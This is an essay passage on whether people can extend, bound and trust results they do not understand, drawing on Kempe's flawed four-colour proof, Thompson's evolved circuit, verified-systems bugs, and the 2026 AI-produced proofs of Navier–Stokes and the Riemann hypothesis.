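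A third way to find errors is to check results that are hard to believe. In July 2025 members of the Lean community looked at an alleged proof of the Collatz conjecture that seemed far too short. It had never passed Lean, and one of its first steps required 2 to be no greater than 3/2. In 2011 Edward Nelson announced that the basic axioms of arithmetic contradict one another. As Klowden and Tao recall, hardly anyone expected this to be true, and he withdrew the claim when mathematicians showed him a subtle flaw. Disbelief gave people a reason to look, but finding the flaw in Nelson's argument required people who could follow it.

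Klowden and Tao compare such first impressions to a smell. Experienced mathematicians often suspect a bad argument before they can say which step fails, partly because it includes no explanation of how to overcome the main difficulty. Klowden and Tao worry that AI systems trained only to satisfy a checker will produce "odorless" proofs, which look well written but give readers little of the usual sense of what is going on. If that happens, people will be less able to notice that something is wrong and will have to rely more on the other two methods.

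Somebody found each of these errors, so we can't tell from them how many remain. They also come from a field with unusually many attentive readers.

### Kempe's two swaps

The best-known mistake in the history of the four-colour theorem shows what it takes to recognize a familiar kind of error. In 1879 Alfred Kempe, a London barrister, published what he thought was a proof. He supposed that some maps needed five colours and considered the smallest such map. It must contain a country with at most five neighbours. If that country is removed, four colours are enough for the rest of the map. If the neighbours use only three of those colours, the missing country can have the fourth.

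The difficult case is a country whose five neighbours use all four colours, say red, blue, yellow, green and blue, in that order around it. Kempe used a *swap*, which starts from one country, follows every connected chain of countries in two chosen colours, and exchanges those colours throughout. The map is still correctly coloured afterwards.

If no chain of red and yellow countries links the red neighbour to the yellow one, a swap turns the red neighbour yellow and leaves red free for the missing country. The same works with green. Otherwise both chains exist, and each acts as a wall:

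- The red–yellow chain separates the first blue neighbour from the green one. A blue–green swap can therefore turn that blue neighbour green without affecting the green one.
- The red–green chain separates the other blue neighbour from the yellow one, so a blue–yellow swap can turn it yellow.

Kempe made both swaps, which left no blue neighbours, and gave blue to the missing country.

Each swap is safe by itself. But the two walls can cross, and the first swap may then turn some of the green countries in the second wall blue. That gap may let the second swap reach the yellow neighbour and turn it blue. Percy Heawood pointed this out in 1890, with a map of 25 countries on which Kempe's method fails.

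Someone who understands the mistake can recognize it in problems unrelated to maps. Suppose a bank account holds £100 and two people each ask to withdraw £80. If the bank checks both requests against the balance before paying either, it will approve both. Each withdrawal is safe alone, but the first removes the condition that made the second safe. A person who knew only that Kempe's proof was wrong, or that it went wrong when a country has five neighbours, would have no reason to connect it to the bank's mistake.

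Even people who don't understand Kempe's error can run any new recolouring method on Heawood's map and see whether the method fails. This mechanical test might well catch another mathematician who repeated the error, but it wouldn't help the bank.

Kempe's proof also shows that readers can understand a proof and still miss an error in it. The error went unnoticed for eleven years, although readers could follow the proof's idea and its clear strategy. The conclusion was true, so nobody doubted it enough to look harder. A proof assistant would have rejected the argument, because nobody could have proved that the second swap was still safe. A certificate protects against a faulty step like this one much better than a reader's understanding does.

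But someone who knows only that a step was rejected can't tell what is still worth keeping. Heawood saw that the error came from making two colour swaps at once, and that with five colours a single swap is always enough. He used the rest of Kempe's argument to prove that no map needs more than five colours.

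## Can people tell where a result they do not understand stops applying?

Anyone who reads the statement of Heawood's five-colour theorem knows that it is about flat maps, even without seeing the proof. Every theorem states its conditions, or *hypotheses*, and nobody can use a theorem in a Lean proof without proving that its hypotheses hold. Designs rarely come with anything comparable. A circuit that has passed its tests will work in some conditions and fail in others, but perhaps nobody has recorded or even knows which. Someone who doesn't understand a result should therefore find it much easier to stay within its limits if it is a theorem than if it is a design.

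### Just outside a theorem's conditions

A theorem may also hold well beyond its hypotheses, and readers can't tell from its statement how far. In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed that if you count the corners of a solid with flat faces, subtract the number of edges and add the number of faces, you usually get 2. A cube, for example, has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces. Suppose someone has a certificate for this formula that covers only convex solids, which have no dents or holes. If they push a pyramid-shaped dent into one face of a cube, four triangles replace that face, and the formula still holds, since 9 − 16 + 9 = 2. But a square picture frame with diagonal joints has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0.

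Augustin-Louis Cauchy's proof, published in 1813, starts by removing one face and stretching the rest of the surface out flat. This is possible for the dented cube but not for the frame, so a reader of the proof can see that dents don't affect the result and that a hole through the solid might. She could still miss other exceptions. Gluing a small cube to the middle of a larger cube's face gives a solid whose surface also stretches flat, but its corners minus its edges plus its faces is 16 − 24 + 11 = 3, not 2. The proof fails at a later step, which assumes that a line between two corners of a face cuts the face in two. One face of this solid is a ring, and a line from an outer corner to an inner corner leaves it in one piece.

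The person with only the certificate can still count the corners, edges and faces of any solid that interests him. Rechecking the proof without the word "convex" may not help him, because if the check fails, he learns only that this proof needs the hypothesis, and the theorem might still hold without it.

Real objects also tend to meet a theorem's hypotheses only approximately. The carpenter with the 3-4-5 triangle might find that his diagonal is 5.01 feet long. The theorem then no longer applies, but his corner is only about a quarter of a degree from square, and a smaller mistake would have left it closer still. Other conclusions fail completely when a hypothesis is slightly off. Two parallel lines on a flat surface never meet, but if one of them tilts by a thousandth of a degree, they do. The two theorems look equally exact, and a user can't tell from their statements which conclusion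 will stay nearly true under small errors. If he knows that his measurements are imprecise, he can ask for a theorem whose hypotheses allow for the error, but he has to realize that he needs one.

### Proofs about working programs

A proof that a program is correct depends on assumptions about the computers and networks it will run on. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three programs with machine-checked proofs. Each keeps copies of the same data on several computers, and its developers set out to prove that users would never see the copies contradict one another in certain precisely defined ways.

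The researchers found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the *shim layer*, the code that connects the verified part of a program to the network and the disk. Three were in the tools that run the verification, and two were in specifications. They found none in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, in more than eight months of looking. Such rules are notoriously hard to implement, and the researchers counted 12 protocol bugs in a year of bug reports for four unverified systems. Those systems were larger and had many more users, so the totals are not directly comparable, but the proofs seem to have prevented bugs in the parts they covered.

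One of the eleven shim-layer bugs is a borderline case. If one of Verdi's servers fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another could crash while listing the requests it had missed. Verdi's tools had generated the faulty function from verified code, and the function followed the protocol correctly. But it ran out of the memory available to it, and the proof did not cover memory. In Chapar's case, somebody had written down the condition that its algorithms require a reliable network. But the program sent messages by a method that can lose or repeat them, and a repeated message could overwrite new data with old.

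The developers surely understood their own proofs, but that was not enough to prevent these bugs. The bugs don't show what happens to people who lack that understanding. Fonseca and colleagues found them by reading the code, looking for mistakes they knew from other systems, and running a tool that simulated network and disk faults. To find most of the bugs, they needed to know how networks and disks fail, but probably not why the protocols work.

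Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, makes a similar point about Raft, the protocol that Verdi uses. According to its *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, the formal specification of Raft leaves out matters such as corrupted messages and how to replace a server. The company used a test that it thinks a junior engineer could write in less than a day, and found bugs in programs based on Raft. It has an interest in recommending tests, but others can check the bugs fairly easily.

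### A circuit that nobody designed

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, let a computer design a circuit by trial and error on a real chip. The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000 by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other (Thompson, 1997, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*). A clock to time the tones would have made this easy, but the circuit had none and could use no parts outside the chip. It had only a hundred *cells*, small units that each combine signals from their neighbours. A cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, whereas one cycle of the slower tone lasts a million nanoseconds, and many people thought the task was impossible.

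A string of 1,800 bits determined what each cell did and which neighbours it took signals from. Thompson started with 50 random strings. The computer loaded each one into the chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored the output. It then kept the best string, made 49 new strings by recombining and slightly altering the more successful ones, and repeated the process. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

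Thompson then held cells at constant values to find out which ones the circuit needed, and found that it needed only 32. A few of these had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held them constant, and much less well for one of them. He suspected that they influenced nearby cells through the power supply or stray electromagnetic fields.

Nobody could have worked out the circuit's limits from its wiring diagram, so Thompson looked for them by experiment. During the evolution, the chip had stayed within about 5 °C of 31 °C, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. When he warmed the chip to 43 °C or cooled it to 23.5 °C, the output was no longer steady for both tones. He also moved the circuit to a different part of the same chip, where its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the final generation was almost perfect there, and a hundred more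 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The original circuit also did worse on another chip of the same model.

Thompson could explain the effect of temperature without knowing how the circuit worked. Since the circuit had no clock, it could only time the tones by the natural behaviour of its components, which changes as they warm up or cool down. Someone who knew this could have predicted, before switching on the light bulb, that a change in temperature could disrupt the circuit.

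Thompson and Paul Layzell later tried to find out how the circuit measured time. They found that whenever the input went high, the circuit settled into a fixed state almost at once and stayed there until the input fell. Within 200 nanoseconds of the fall, the output correctly showed whether the input had been high for a long or a short time. They had looked for activity in between in several ways, including measuring the chip's power consumption, and detected none. Neither a simulation nor a copy they built from separate chips reproduced the circuit's behaviour. They guessed that a tiny, unintended store of charge was slowly filling or draining, but they could not be sure. The cells with no connections lay along the paths of signals whose timing was critical, and seemed to adjust the delays.

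The analysis did settle one question about the circuit's limits. Some circuits run normally for a long time and then suddenly start behaving differently, which the brief tests during evolution would never have revealed. Thompson and Layzell concluded that such a change was very unlikely in this circuit because it returned to a known, stable state in every cycle of the input. They never found out how the circuit kept time, so people can learn about a particular limit even when their understanding is very incomplete, as long as they understand the relevant part.

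Thompson also wanted to evolve circuits that would work in a wider range of conditions. He planned to test every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and to score it on how well it worked across all of them. He described a strategy for evolving robust circuits in *Explorations in design space* (1999) and returned to the subject with Layzell in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000). He had warned at the start that he might not succeed, because nobody could expose the circuits to every combination of conditions. For example, a radio transmitter in the next room might disrupt a circuit that had passed every test.

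### Designs found in simulation

Computers search for designs more often in a simulator than on real hardware. A design found in a simulator can't depend on an effect the simulator leaves out, so it will have nothing like Thompson's unconnected cells. But such an effect may still stop the design from working on real hardware.

*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes a computer search for better ways to detect gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space produced by violent events such as black hole collisions. The LIGO detectors in the United States send laser light along two arms, each 4 km long, and compare the light that returns. The researchers described a grid of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters with hundreds of adjustable numbers, and their program used about 1.5 million hours of processor time to adjust them.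 It found 50 designs that outperformed Voyager, a proposed successor to the present detectors, even after the researchers had tuned Voyager for the same frequencies. In the frequency range for studying what happens after two neutron stars merge, the best design was on average about four times as sensitive as Voyager. These figures come from simulation, and the researchers built none of the detectors.

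The researchers explained three of the designs in detail, after removing parts that made little difference to the sensitivity. Most of the designs they examined use two lasers to feed the arms separately instead of splitting one beam between them, and the researchers showed why this gives the same response as LIGO's layout. One of the three, intended to detect exploding stars, uses the pressure of light on 10-gram mirrors to amplify the signal about a thousandfold. The other designs are in a public collection that the researchers hope will give people new ideas.

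Krenn and colleagues realized only after simplifying the designs that some would have far too much *thermal noise*, in this case small random movements in the mirror coatings due to heat. The program had not included this noise when it compared designs. They knew that mirrors further apart allow a wider beam, which reduces the noise, so they raised the minimum distance from 10 cm to 5 m and optimized the designs again. Even so, the design meant for general use needs better coatings to achieve its full improvement at low frequencies. They found this limit because they knew about other sources of noise in real mirrors, which is knowledge of detectors in general rather than of these particular designs.

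The wireless chips that Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton designs with AI are a more practical example. *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives* (Karahan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for designing the structures that guide and radiate high-frequency signals. Engineers usually choose these structures from templates and adjust them by hand, which takes years of expertise. Karahan and colleagues report that their method takes minutes and has produced single structures and complete broadband circuits. Sengupta has said that people cannot really understand the resulting shapes, although the shapes can work better than conventional ones.

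He also warns that some of the designs are flawed, according to Electronics For You's *AI-Driven Design of Advanced Wireless Chips*, so people still have to check them. An engineer can do this fairly well even if she can't explain a shape. Physicists know the equations for electromagnetic fields, and the specification lists the frequencies at which the structure has to work, so she can simulate or measure it at each one. She can also vary every dimension slightly to see whether small manufacturing errors would matter. FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design* reports that devices made with a similar method keep performing well despite such errors. Sengupta's group hopes to design an entire wireless chip this way, which would be harder to check because the parts can also affect one another.

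### Testing and monitoring instead

Defenders of opaque results can reply that nobody needs to understand a design's limits if people can find them by testing. They can even put a number on their confidence. If a design fails in a fraction p of uses, the chance that n random trials all succeed is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

which is about 5% when pn is 3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, people can therefore be 95% confident that the design fails less than once in a thousand uses. The calculation uses nothing about how the design works. It does assume, as computational reliabilism does, that the uses people care about resemble the ones they have tested.

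To find out where a design fails, and not just how often, people have to vary the conditions deliberately. Ten settings for each of five conditions make 100,000 combinations. Testing them all would take about six days at five seconds per test, the time Thompson's computer took, and with eight conditions it would take almost 16 years. Some understanding makes this much quicker. Changing the temperature of Thompson's circuit shifted the frequencies at which its output switched. If an engineer knows that warming always shifts them in the same direction, she needs to test only the hottest and coldest temperatures at which people will use it.

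Tests are also less informative if a program has been optimizing designs to pass them. Krenn and colleagues calculated sensitivity at 100 frequencies in each range. When they used fewer, the program sometimes produced useless designs with very narrow peaks of sensitivity at the frequencies being scored. A person who didn't know how these designs worked could have exposed them by testing a few frequencies in between. Anyone who relies on tests should therefore withhold some from the design program.

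Fonseca and colleagues used their experience to write a set of automatic tests that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. The tests can repeat or reorder messages, interrupt writing to disk and produce false error reports, and none of this requires examining the verified code. Because they were written after the bugs were found, the figure doesn't show how many new bugs they would catch. Tests of this kind are practical because networks and disks fail in a fairly small number of familiar ways. The tests missed the crash in Verdi's generated code because they didn't simulate its cause, a shortage of memory.

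Testing can therefore replace understanding the design when people can list the relevant conditions in advance and try enough combinations of them. The structures on a wireless chip nearly meet both requirements. But writing the list takes knowledge of the subject. Thompson tried his circuit in another part of his chip because he knew that supposedly identical components differ slightly. A user who thought of the chip as a grid of identical cells would have had no reason to run that test.

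Monitoring a design while people use it can reveal failures that nobody thought to list. A device containing Thompson's circuit could play it a known tone every minute and sound an alarm whenever the answer was wrong. This would catch problems due to heat, age or something unexpected. However, it works only if people know the right answer and can tolerate up to a minute of wrong ones. An engineer can't test a bridge this way, because the first failure may be a collapse.

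People also have to monitor the right thing. Doctors who looked only at recordings of their patients' heartbeats would have wrongly thought that encainide and flecainide were helping.

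## How long does it take to understand a machine-made proof?

Someone who can't extend a result, or tell where it stops applying, may only have to wait until somebody explains it. If the wait is short, the argument from abilities matters much less in practice. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced proofs about two of the most famous problems in mathematics. People have been trying to understand the proofs since then, and the dates give some idea of how long this takes.

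Mathematicians come to understand a proof gradually, so the answer depends on when we stop the clock. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, divides the route from an open problem to a textbook into five stages:

- Somebody finds a solution.
- Somebody verifies it.
- Somebody writes it up so that other mathematicians can follow it.
- Other mathematicians digest it, accept it and use it in their own work.
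- The result enters the textbooks in its most natural form, with the best proof rather than the first one.

He thinks the last stage is the slowest and the hardest to speed up with AI. He also thinks it is the most valuable, partly because many applications become feasible only after people have digested the theory behind them.

Tao predicted that if AI became reasonably good at research mathematics, unfinished work would pile up at every stage. Proofs would appear faster than people could verify them, and verified proofs faster than anyone could write readable accounts. Even well-written papers would overwhelm volunteer referees, and mathematicians would publish too many to work into textbooks. One of these backlogs had already begun. A website that collects Erdős's problems had received dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of them probably correct. No expert had volunteered to check and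 vouch for a substantial number of them, and some of the people who submitted these said they weren't qualified to do so themselves.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

Tao's essay is dated August 18th 2026. Three weeks later, on September 8th, OpenAI announced its proof about fluids in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). According to the company's timings, which Willison (2026) quotes in a post of the same title, its agents took about 88 hours to find the proof, and formalizing and verifying it in Lean took another 17. Together, the first two of Tao's stages took less than four and a half days.

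The third stage went less well. Two weeks after the announcement, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that few mathematicians doubted the result of the 166-page paper, because the Lean version had compiled. But James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much", though it might help the field after serious rewriting.

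Gómez-Serrano complained that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how its idea could be useful elsewhere. Tao finds the same fault in AI-written proofs generally, which often cover trivial steps at length and the most original ones only briefly. He adds that human authors usually leave some trace of a step they struggled with, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which shows readers where to slow down. A very polished AI proof may contain no such signs.

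This evidence comes from a few experts, and nobody tested what readers of the paper could do. Some of the experts were also involved in a dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who called the paper "terribly written", had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge and believes OpenAI knew a good deal about their approach. OpenAI denies having used their prompts or proofs. Buckmaster criticized his own rushed paper almost as harshly, although he said its introduction at least contained all the key ideas.

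On September 11th, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, including Maynard, published a statement criticizing "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. Maynard told NPR that the point had always been to gain the understanding behind the answer, not only to answer the question. The statement is good evidence of what leading mathematicians want from a proof, but not of how much they had understood of this one.

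Two weeks is also a short time in which to absorb 166 pages of new mathematics, whoever wrote them. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the first Millennium Prize problem to be solved, in three papers between November 2002 and July 2003, totalling about 70 pages. He understood his own argument and travelled to the United States to lecture on it, but three teams of mathematicians took until 2006 to publish full accounts. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, seems to have expected such delays. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

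On November 20th, ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution of their own, Understanding AI reports. They had been working on the problem for almost a year, with a great deal of help from AI, and Buckmaster says their breakthrough came on August 15th, before OpenAI's agents had started. Their result suggests that people who know a problem well can get further with AI tools, but it is weak evidence of what anybody learned from OpenAI's paper. Anyone who studies that paper also has to remember that it differs in places from the argument Lean checked.

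### Seventeen million lines

Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), he and Claude began serious work on October 6th and reached the generalized version on November 16th. He released 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with a four-page note instead of a paper. Once the files had compiled, one independent checker took about three and a quarter minutes to check the whole proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day later the organizations behind Lean and Mathlib declared "full confidence" in the proof.

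Alpöge did not claim to understand all of it. He wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before he had "mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces passages in which he describes steering the work towards a combination of two ideas that had succeeded in a simpler setting. From then on, Claude often outpaced him and used mathematics he doesn't know well. He knows the strategy and where it came from but can't yet vouch for every part, and he plans to study the argument and write it up properly. People have little reason to understate how well they understand their own discovery, so his account is more convincing than most testimony on the subject.

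ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that only one of the files contained any comments, so the code offered readers very little help. But volunteers who mapped the proof found that the final argument makes up only 6.6% of it. The rest builds the tools the argument needs, including many well-established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean. Specialists already understand those theories from books and papers, so they have much less new mathematics to learn than they might expect from 17 million lines.

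The volunteers then tried to shrink the proof by deleting everything the main theorems didn't use. This removed 8% at most, and they never got the smaller version to compile. On November 25th Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, published a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original. He had worked on it with colleagues and Claude, which wrote all the code. They expanded the definitions until the proof was one long, flat argument, looked for simplifications that the boundaries between files had hidden, and then condensed it again. Some parts needed completely new arguments. A programmer outside the company said that when Anthropic's version appeared, he was about 70% of the way to his own short version, using a $100 ChatGPT subscription.

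Shortening a formal proof has evidently become quick and fairly cheap, and a checker can confirm that the shorter proof is still valid. But no mathematician had read the compact version through when it appeared. Sernau's team also published a version meant to be easier to follow, which is about four times as long.

### What people could explain after twelve days

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, began writing an account of the mathematics with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes a 265-page draft dated November 22nd, in which several intermediate results still lacked a proof that people could readily follow. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that he has also explained the basic argument in 15 steps. The argument connects the prime numbers with *elliptic curves*, a family of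 curves that number theorists have studied for over a century, and with *theta functions*, which are highly symmetric infinite sums.

One of the proof's central ideas is a conflict between divisibility and size. For example, a whole number divisible by 1,000 must be either 0 or at least 1,000 in size, so if it is also smaller than 1,000, it must be 0. The proof constructs objects that are highly divisible but limited in size, and this conflict eventually leads to the required estimates.

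A mathematician can remember an idea like this and try it on another problem. Within about ten days of the release, people had an outline of the proof but were still far from able to supply the details.

Drafts of the details do exist. Root.cz mentions a 1,687-page account from one project and a 1,155-page account from the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki. AI did much of the work on both, and nobody has independently reviewed either in full. Readers can connect the steps to the Lean code, but the kernel has not checked the prose. At ten pages a day, one person would need nearly four months to read the shorter account. So AI can produce an explanation of a very long proof within days, but it speeds up the reading much less than the writing.

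Early in December, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that Maynard said no human yet fully understood the proof, but that he was "super excited" that somebody had solved the problem. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reprints a newspaper report from the day of the announcement, which said he was 98 or 99 percent certain that the proof was correct.

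People may have generalized the result without fully understanding it. On November 29th, nine days after the original proof, the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to the zeta functions of two large classes of number fields. An independent check the next day confirmed that the Lean code compiles. But the code assumes three theorems from the literature without proving them, and somebody still has to confirm that it states them correctly. If the extension holds up, it would suggest that people can extend a proof before they understand it thoroughly. It wouldn't show that they can do so with no understanding, because Alpöge knew enough of the argument to write in his note that he expected an extension of this kind, and Axiom's staff may also have known more than the theorem's statement.

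### A proof that its author can explain

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, *Hurried Announcement* (2026), by the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil, made public a very different attempt by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome. Masullo had been working on the generalized Riemann hypothesis for almost 12 years, and he wrote his draft of more than 900 pages without AI. Brian Conrad, his doctoral supervisor at Stanford, had spent months examining it closely and sending him corrections. They had hoped to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the writing before announcing anything.

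Conrad, a distinguished mathematician, considers Masullo's proof credible and without major gaps, but he is Masullo's former adviser, and other people have only just begun to check it. Masullo said the paper was "in no way in a state that is fit for submission or dissemination". He can presumably explain his proof, but nobody has verified it, whereas computers verified Alpöge's within a day even though nobody fully understands it.

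The comparison suggests that people take a long time to understand a very long proof even when another person wrote it. Conrad needed months, although he knows the field and could question the author. The main difference is that readers of Alpöge's proof can question Claude rather than an author. Claude's answers don't come with the certificate that makes the proof itself trustworthy.

Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Tao had suggested in August that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, a rule that would have kept this proof out of the journals. He thinks a proof nobody can explain is incomplete, even if a machine has verified it. The rule would be easy to apply and would discourage people from leaving the hard work to others. It also gives a definite test of whether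 somebody has understood a proof.

But a rule for journals doesn't have to stop people from releasing a proof elsewhere. If Alpöge had kept his proof private until he could lecture on it, nobody else could have checked it, shortened it or begun to explain it. Other mathematicians might have spent that time trying to prove something he already knew to be true. Early release works best for a result like this one, though, because so many people want to understand it that somebody will do the work.

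### Hundreds of proofs at once

OpenAI's October release gives a better idea of what happens when proofs arrive faster than people can read them. Even the reported totals differ. The usual count is 722 manuscripts, while Understanding AI gives 706 significant results. The two needn't match, because OpenAI groups related manuscripts into families.

*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) reports that the collection's documentation describes results at different stages of verification, with Lean versions for about 42% of the main ones. The share of manuscripts is lower, as only 162 of the 722 had a Lean proof at the time of the release. On either count, most of the release had not completed Tao's second stage by machine, so the first backlog he predicted has appeared as well as the second. The Lean code alone is 26 million lines, one and a half times as long as Alpöge's proof.

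Most accounts of how readable the manuscripts are come from people who looked at only a few. Dongryul Kim, for example, found one that simplified his research but gave him no intelligible reason for its conclusion. Aryal instead measured the structure of the Lean proofs.

### Measuring repetition

Authors who need the same piece of reasoning several times can prove it once, as an intermediate claim, and then refer back to it. This makes a proof shorter, and usually better organized as well. Aryal measures how much of the available shortening an author has achieved. Lean turns every proof into a tree of small steps, so its size is the number of steps in the tree, and his program then works like this:

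1. It replaces every use of an intermediate claim with the whole proof of that claim. Suppose an author proves a claim in 50 steps and uses it four times. The expanded proof contains those 50 steps four times over. Call the size of the fully expanded proof S.
2. It calculates how small the proof becomes with the author's own claims, keeping only those that save space. Call this size A.
3. It searches the expanded proof for every piece that occurs more than once, whether or not the author noticed, and turns it into a claim wherever that saves space. Call this size G.
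4. It compares how many times each method has halved the proof.

For a whole collection, the share of the available compression that the authors achieved is

$$\frac{\sum \log_2 (S/A)}{\sum \log_2 (S/G)}$$

where both sums run over all the proofs. Suppose that one proof has 800 steps when expanded, 400 with the author's claims, and 200 with the best claims the program can find. The author has halved it once when it was possible to halve it twice, so the share is 50%.

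Aryal compiled a random sample of 96 of the 524 Lean projects in OpenAI's collection and measured nearly 26,000 proofs of at least ten steps. These proofs achieved 31% of the available compression, compared with 73% for about 143,000 proofs in Mathlib. An AI system's solutions to 2025 Putnam competition problems achieved 30%, and Math Inc's sphere-packing proof achieved only 14%.

OpenAI's proofs contain more intermediate claims than Mathlib's, but many of these claims don't shorten the proof because it refers to them only once. The proofs also repeat pieces of reasoning that they never state as intermediate claims. Forty percent of OpenAI's proofs are longer with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% of Mathlib's.

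### What the comparison rules out

Part of the gap comes from automation. Lean users can call procedures that fill in routine arithmetic, and these generate long, repetitive stretches of proof that no author can reorganize. These procedures appear in 21% of OpenAI's proofs and 4% of Mathlib's. Aryal found a smaller gap among proofs without them, with 55% for OpenAI and 86% for Mathlib.

Longer proofs might also be harder to organize, so Aryal grouped the proofs by their expanded size. In every group from 30 steps up, Mathlib's proofs achieved more of the available compression than OpenAI's.

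Mathlib may be an unfairly high standard, because volunteers review and shorten its proofs before accepting them. He therefore also measured two research projects that people had written to prove particular theorems. Their proofs scored 61% overall, and those without automation scored 82%, which is close to Mathlib's score. So ordinary human authors seem to organize their proofs much better than these AI systems did. But the two projects contained only about 3,200 proofs, and other people's work may differ. He did not control separately for subject matter here, though it should matter less when the program compares each proof with its own expanded form.

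This is one person's study, and Claude wrote the code for it. Aryal published the code and tested his measurements against theorems they must satisfy. One test initially failed for more than half of the Mathlib proofs it covered, which led him to two mistakes in the program. After he corrected these and a few rarer ones, every proof passed. These checks and corrections make the figures more trustworthy.

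The difference is smaller than the percentages suggest, because most proofs contain very little repetition. By his figures, turning the remaining repeated pieces into claims would shorten OpenAI's proofs by about 5% on average and Mathlib's by less than 1%. Only about one OpenAI proof in ninety would shrink by half.

### Why a short proof may still be opaque

Aryal measured how well authors organized their formal proofs, not how well anyone understands them, and his examples show that a badly organized proof can establish a well-understood result. The sphere-packing proof did worst, yet mathematicians understand Viazovska's theorems well. Mathlib's worst cases are calculations. One proves that the determinant of a well-known table of numbers is 1. Its expanded version has 561,653 steps, and the author's claims don't reduce that number. Better claims would reduce it to 21,052, but mathematicians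 wouldn't understand the result any better, because it was already clear.

Short proofs can also be very hard to understand. Zagier's proof about sums of two squares is one sentence long, and Spivak's version with windmills is longer but easier to follow. Sernau's two versions of the Riemann proof differ in the same way, and the one meant for people to read has four times as many lines as the other.

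The measure also misses the kind of shortening that probably contributes most to understanding. Aryal's program detects repetition only when two pieces are identical, but a good lemma is usually a general statement that applies to many different cases. In the chessboard argument, the lemma is that every domino covers one white square and one black. Expanding a formal proof that applied it to 31 different dominoes would produce 31 similar pieces, no two identical, so the program would not count any shortening from the idea that explains the whole result.

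His figures are still useful indirect evidence. They fit Litt's complaint that AI-written proofs lack new objects and terms, and they are based on thousands of proofs rather than one expert's impression. They suggest that people who want to reuse OpenAI's proofs will have to reorganize them somewhat first. They don't show how long that will take, and Sernau's experience suggests that AI could do much of it quickly.

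### Which proofs will take longest

The time needed to understand such proofs has varied enormously so far. Mathematicians had understood the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture before OpenAI announced it, and were extending it the same month. The four-colour theorem was proved in 1976 and still has no simple explanation. The difference depends mainly on whether a proof contains an idea that experts can connect with what they already know, or only a long list of cases. Who or what wrote the proof matters much less, since people designed the proof of the four-colour theorem.

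On this evidence, the Riemann proof looks more like the disproof of Erdős's conjecture. It has an idea that somebody can state, and much of its length is mathematics that specialists already know. I would be surprised if mathematicians still didn't understand it in fifty years, but after twelve days it is far too early to predict whether they will need one year or ten.

Fame also affects how long understanding takes. More than a hundred people joined the effort to check, map and shorten the Riemann proof, and several were writing explanations within days. Hardly any other result will attract so much help. A correct proof of a minor theorem could stay at Tao's second stage for years because nobody gets round to reading it, even if it isn't especially hard, and a great many of these intellectual debts could build up. Most will do no harm, since few people need a minor theorem. But a mathematician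 like Kim, who does need one, may have to work out the explanation alone.

To deal with this, Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being the first to solve a problem and more for explaining, refereeing and reorganizing what others have proved. He also expects AI to become considerably better at writing up proofs, which would shorten the third stage. But he doesn't think authors and their tools can speed up the fourth by themselves, because it consists of other people reading the work and deciding to use it.
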